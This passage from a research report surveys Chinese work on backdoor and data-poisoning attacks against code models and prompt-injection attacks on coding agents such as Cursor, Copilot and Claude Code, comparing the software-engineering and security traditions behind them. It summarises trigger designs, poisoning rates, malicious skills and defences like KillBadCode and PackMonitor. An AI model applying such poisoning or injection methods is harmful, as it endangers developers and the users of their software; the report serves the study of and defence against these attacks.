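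The Chinese-language review also found only two papers from 2020 to 2023 on defending code models against backdoors, both about finding poisoned training data. It suggested that word-level defences might catch triggers hidden in names. Members of the group later published EliBadCode, which removes backdoors from trained models, and KillBadCode, which tests code one token at a time. The review may not have prompted either project, since both could already have been under way, but they show the group working through a problem it had defined as part of software engineering.

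Xing Hu and Xin Xia connect Peking University's work with Zhejiang University's. They co-authored CodePoisoner, the Peking-led attack on defect and clone detectors, and later HFuzzer, the Zhejiang search for invented package names. Xia has a background in software engineering. He directed a laboratory for software-engineering technology at Huawei before joining Zhejiang and has won nine distinguished paper awards from the field's main professional society, according to a speaker's biography from APSEC (2025), a software-engineering conference. He also co-chaired the industry track at ASE 2025, according to the conference's *Message from the Chairs* (2025).

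Researchers at Tsinghua University tested their defence, PackMonitor, on programming tasks from HFuzzer. Their test material therefore came from software engineers, but this does not show that the idea of blocking invented names did too.

Yao Wan of Huazhong University of Science and Technology published a neural code search model in 2019, three years before the poisoning experiments on code search. Researchers at the same university later worked on rewritten code as a trigger, on AIShellJack, and on the MalSkills scan of skill registries. These researchers may not all belong to one group, because large universities often have separate schools for software engineering and computer security.

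Chinese researchers also helped build the models that they and others later attacked. Gu and colleagues, led from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, applied deep learning to code search in 2018. The Nanjing group's Chinese-language review reports that their model did 33 percent better than one older search method and 71 percent better than another. CodeBERT, the most common target of the early backdoor experiments, came from the Harbin Institute of Technology, Sun Yat-sen University and Microsoft's research laboratory in China. Someone who has trained such a model already has the data, the code and a way to measure its accuracy, and needs to add only poisoned data to attack it. But anyone could download CodeBERT, and much of the data came from elsewhere, including CodeSearchNet, which came from GitHub.

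### Backdoor studies by venue and institution

The two Nanjing-led reviews list where each paper appeared. The next table groups these venues by field. It counts programming-language conferences as software engineering, as Chen and colleagues do in the English-language review.

| Field of the conference or journal | Chinese-language review, 32 papers | English-language review, 68 papers | The 16 backdoor attacks among the 68 |
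|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 10 | 24 | 6 |
| Artificial intelligence | 7 | 11 | 4 |
| Computer security | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| Other | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Preprint only | 9 | 15 | 1 |

Software engineering is the largest group in each column but never a majority. AI and security venues together published eight backdoor-attack papers, compared with six at software-engineering venues. The increase from 32 to 68 papers overstates the field's growth because the second review, besides covering nine more months, searched with 407 combinations of keywords and followed the references of the papers it found.

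At least four of the 16 attacks have first authors at mainland Chinese universities: Wan and colleagues' attack on code search (Huazhong), BADCODE (Nanjing), CodePoisoner (Peking) and BadCS (Harbin Institute of Technology, Shenzhen). The number may be higher, because Chen and colleagues do not list the authors' institutions. Four attacks are a quarter of the total, which does not show that mainland universities were more prominent in this area than in software engineering as a whole.

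Only two of the four papers appeared at software-engineering venues. BADCODE appeared at ACL, a language-processing conference, although its first author belonged to a software-engineering laboratory, so a paper's venue is a poor guide to its authors' background. Both reviews end too early to cover the newer work on coding agents.

### National programmes on trustworthy software

Long before anyone attacked a code model, China was funding research on whether software can be trusted. In *High Confidence Software Engineering Technologies* (2003), Chen, Wang and Dong of the National University of Defense Technology discussed how to make software reliable, safe and secure, mainly with formal methods, which use mathematics to specify programs and prove that they behave correctly. In 2007, the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's main funder of basic research, invited proposals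 for a major research plan on trustworthy software.

The *2007 Project Guide* for the plan concentrated on software for critical national uses and planned demonstrations in embedded systems (computers built into other equipment) and network applications. *The Fundamental Research for Trustworthy Software* (He, 2024), a book about the plan, lists its four problems:

- measuring and modelling the trustworthiness of software;
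- building and verifying trustworthy software;
- controlling how it changes over time;
- building and evaluating the environment in which it runs.

The Chinese-language *Closing Review* of the plan (He, Shan and colleagues, 2018) defined trustworthy software as software that always behaves and produces results as people expect, and that keeps working when something interferes with it. A model with a backdoor does not meet this definition. The review also recommended a new research plan on the trustworthiness of "intelligent" software, two years before the first backdoor attack covered in the Nanjing reviews.

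Some of the institutions that study attacks on code models have also worked on trustworthy software. Peking University had a national grant for research on trusted software from 2012 to 2014, according to its project page, *Research on the Foundational Theory, Method, and Technologies of Trusted Software* (2021). The National University of Defense Technology, where Lin and colleagues later planted vulnerable examples in a code store, had worked on trust in shared code under the 863 Programme, a state programme for advanced technology. In *Network-Based Large-Scale Collaborative Development and Evolution of Trustworthy Software*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2014) proposed judging software by records of how people had developed, shared and used it. Such records would help developers decide which code to put into a retrieval store.

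However, none of this shows that the programmes led to the attack research. The 2007 guide concerns conventional software, and the same universities could have produced the later studies without it. The grants also don't show which field shaped the research, because the National Natural Science Foundation evidently supported both software engineering and computer security. The Nanjing group's Chinese-language review lists two grants from the foundation, and a rival review from a school of computer security lists six.

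### Methods taken from software engineering

Backdoor attacks began in image recognition. BadNets, a 2017 study from New York University, made a model misread pictures that contained a small added pattern. Code can't be altered as freely as pixels, because random words stop a program from compiling, so CodePoisoner uses changes that keep the program working.

Software engineers routinely change code without altering what it does, for instance when they tidy it up. Attacks on code models were already using such changes. Of the 56 attack papers that Chen and colleagues reviewed, 40 concern adversarial attacks, in which the attacker makes small changes to the input, typically renaming variables or adding dead code, until an unpoisoned model gives a wrong answer. Ye and colleagues at Huazhong went further and rewrote loops and other code that the program needs.

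The Nanjing group's Chinese-language review credits the first backdoor in a code model to Ramakrishnan and a colleague at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who used dead code as a trigger in 2020. Wan and colleagues in Wuhan brought this kind of trigger to code search. The same review describes the Wuhan work as the basis for Nanjing's BADCODE, which replaced the conspicuous dead code with fragments of names.

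KillBadCode, the Nanjing detector, also builds on American work. Chen and colleagues credit Hindle and others, a team in California, with introducing the kind of statistical model it uses to software engineering in 2012. The detector is therefore a good example of software engineering's influence, but the field is international, and Chinese groups used other people's results.

Fuzzing comes from both software engineering and security research, so its use alone doesn't show which field a paper's researchers took it from. Software engineers use it to find bugs, and security researchers use it to find bugs that an attacker could exploit. HFuzzer explicitly adapts fuzzing, but its main comparison was with GPTFuzzer, a jailbreak tool from security research. LateBA, one of the 16 backdoor attacks in the English-language review, uses the fuzzing tool AFL to help choose where in a program to place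 its trigger.

PackMonitor checks package names with a finite automaton, a machine that reads one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed set of states. Compilers have long used automata in much the same way to recognise names and numbers in source code. Automata are standard material in any computer science degree, so a researcher in language processing could have had the same idea without any contact with software engineering.

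CIPR, the Zhejiang benchmark of poisoned repositories, has a more distinctive design. It gives agents realistic tasks in real projects and automatically checks whether they completed them, a method of testing coding agents that SWE-bench, from Princeton University in the United States, had already made common. This let the CIPR team compare security across ordinary programming tasks, which they could not have done with a list of harmful commands. The method also depends on the check working with every agent, and it is doubtful that it works with Claude Code.

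User studies are also common in software engineering, where researchers often want to know whether programmers notice a problem. The BADCODE and SABER teams ran them, as did Ye and colleagues. These studies are more informative than an automatic score for how natural a trigger looks. But the groups were very small, and people who know they are looking for poison probably find more of it than a programmer in a hurry would.

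### The influence of computer security

Computer security researchers usually begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and can change. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to 79 papers on code models. Six of the survey's seven authors work at Xi'an Jiaotong University's school of cyber science and engineering, and the other works at the university's school of software engineering. They divide attacks by whether they damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, the three properties that security researchers traditionally try to protect.

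Researchers from the rival field also see software engineers as the main authors of earlier surveys. They classify five of the eight surveys in their comparison as software engineering, two as software security and one as AI security. They complain that few of these surveys systematically examine the attacker's abilities.

Their rule is that an attacker who can only add training data should control no more than 5 percent of it. They therefore call the rates in two earlier studies, Ramakrishnan (5 to 20 percent) and BADCODE (5 to 12 percent), impractically high. In BADCODE's main results, the attack's success rate fell sharply with less poison, so the criticism is fair. It is less fair to Ramakrishnan, whose attack also worked at 1 percent according to both Nanjing-led reviews.

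Judgments of an attack depend heavily on the threat model. Wan and colleagues altered about 6 percent of the training data, nearly the same share as BADCODE did for the same search word. Chen and colleagues classify both attacks as data poisoning. Yang and colleagues reach different verdicts on the two because they class Wan's attack as model poisoning, where the attacker controls the training and Yang's limit does not apply.

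A 5 percent limit is also generous, since it would let an attacker alter about 20,600 functions in the data used for BADCODE. Security researchers were right to ask what an attacker can do, but they are still assuming the answer.

The work on agents owes more to security than the early poisoning experiments do:

- AIShellJack took its harmful instructions from Atomic Red Team, a library for testing security software.
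- The Zhejiang team behind the Cuckoo attack applied for CVE numbers and proposed a new type of software weakness to MITRE.
- The two Hong Kong attacks, ImportSnare and QueryIPI, belong to lines of research on poisoned retrieval and prompt injection that began with general language models, not with programming tools.

QueryIPI's cycle of rewriting a text, scoring it and keeping the best version also resembles fuzzing. The resemblance is weak evidence that the Hong Kong researchers drew on software engineering, because automated searches for jailbreaks work in much the same way and are closer to QueryIPI in purpose.

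AI research also influenced the work. *A Disguised Wolf Is More Harmful Than a Toothless Tiger*, the Beijing Jiaotong study of backdoors that respond to the user's skill, starts from earlier findings on the robustness of deep learning and describes the attack as a game between attacker and victim. Little in this approach is specific to software engineering except the code the model writes.

The evidence suggests that software-engineering research fairly strongly influenced early work on attacking and defending code models, especially at Nanjing, Peking and Zhejiang universities. For coding agents, software engineering supplied realistic projects and tasks, while most attack methods came from security research.

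### Products tested and attackers left out

The Chinese and mixed teams mostly tested American products. The table lists the coding tools in five studies and leaves out tests that used only a language model.

| Study | Coding tools | Chinese tools among them |
|---|---|---|
| AIShellJack | Cursor, GitHub Copilot | none |
| ImportSnare | Cursor, GitHub Copilot | none |
| QueryIPI | Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Cline, Trae, Windsurf | Trae (ByteDance) |
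| Cuckoo attack | Cline, GitHub Copilot, Augment, Cursor, Trae, Windsurf, Lingma, Zed | Trae, Lingma (Alibaba) |
| CIPR | Codex, OpenCode, Claude Code | none |

The two Chinese tools did not resist the attacks better than the others. The Cuckoo attack worked on both, and QueryIPI had a higher success rate on the real version of Trae than on Cursor or Copilot. But two tools are too few to compare countries or to show much about the security of Chinese coding tools in general.

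The choice of language models is more balanced. ImportSnare tested DeepSeek as well as GPT-4o and Claude, and SkillJect tuned its attacks on the Chinese model GLM-4.7. Software-engineering researchers in China also rely less on closed models. Williams and colleagues found that 10 percent of the ICSE papers on language models written entirely in China used commercial models alone, compared with 35 percent of those written entirely in the United States. Open models suit poisoning research, which needs access to the training process.

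This research rarely studies real attackers. A typical experiment sets the attacker's goal in advance and measures how a model or tool responds. This is a sensible way to compare tools, but it doesn't show which attacks people would choose, how much effort they would spend or when they would give up. The attackers who compromised axios spent their effort on a false identity and a staged video meeting with the maintainer, tactics that none of the poisoning experiments would have covered.

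Huazhong's MalSkills and the joint Chinese and Singaporean MalSkillBench are exceptions, because both studied malicious skills that strangers had published. Most of the malicious ClawHub skills in MalSkillBench relied on one trick, the fake prerequisite. AIShellJack's harmful instructions, by contrast, cover 70 techniques, and each instruction counts equally towards the success rate. If real attackers mostly repeat a few techniques, their success rate could be far higher or lower than the experiment's.
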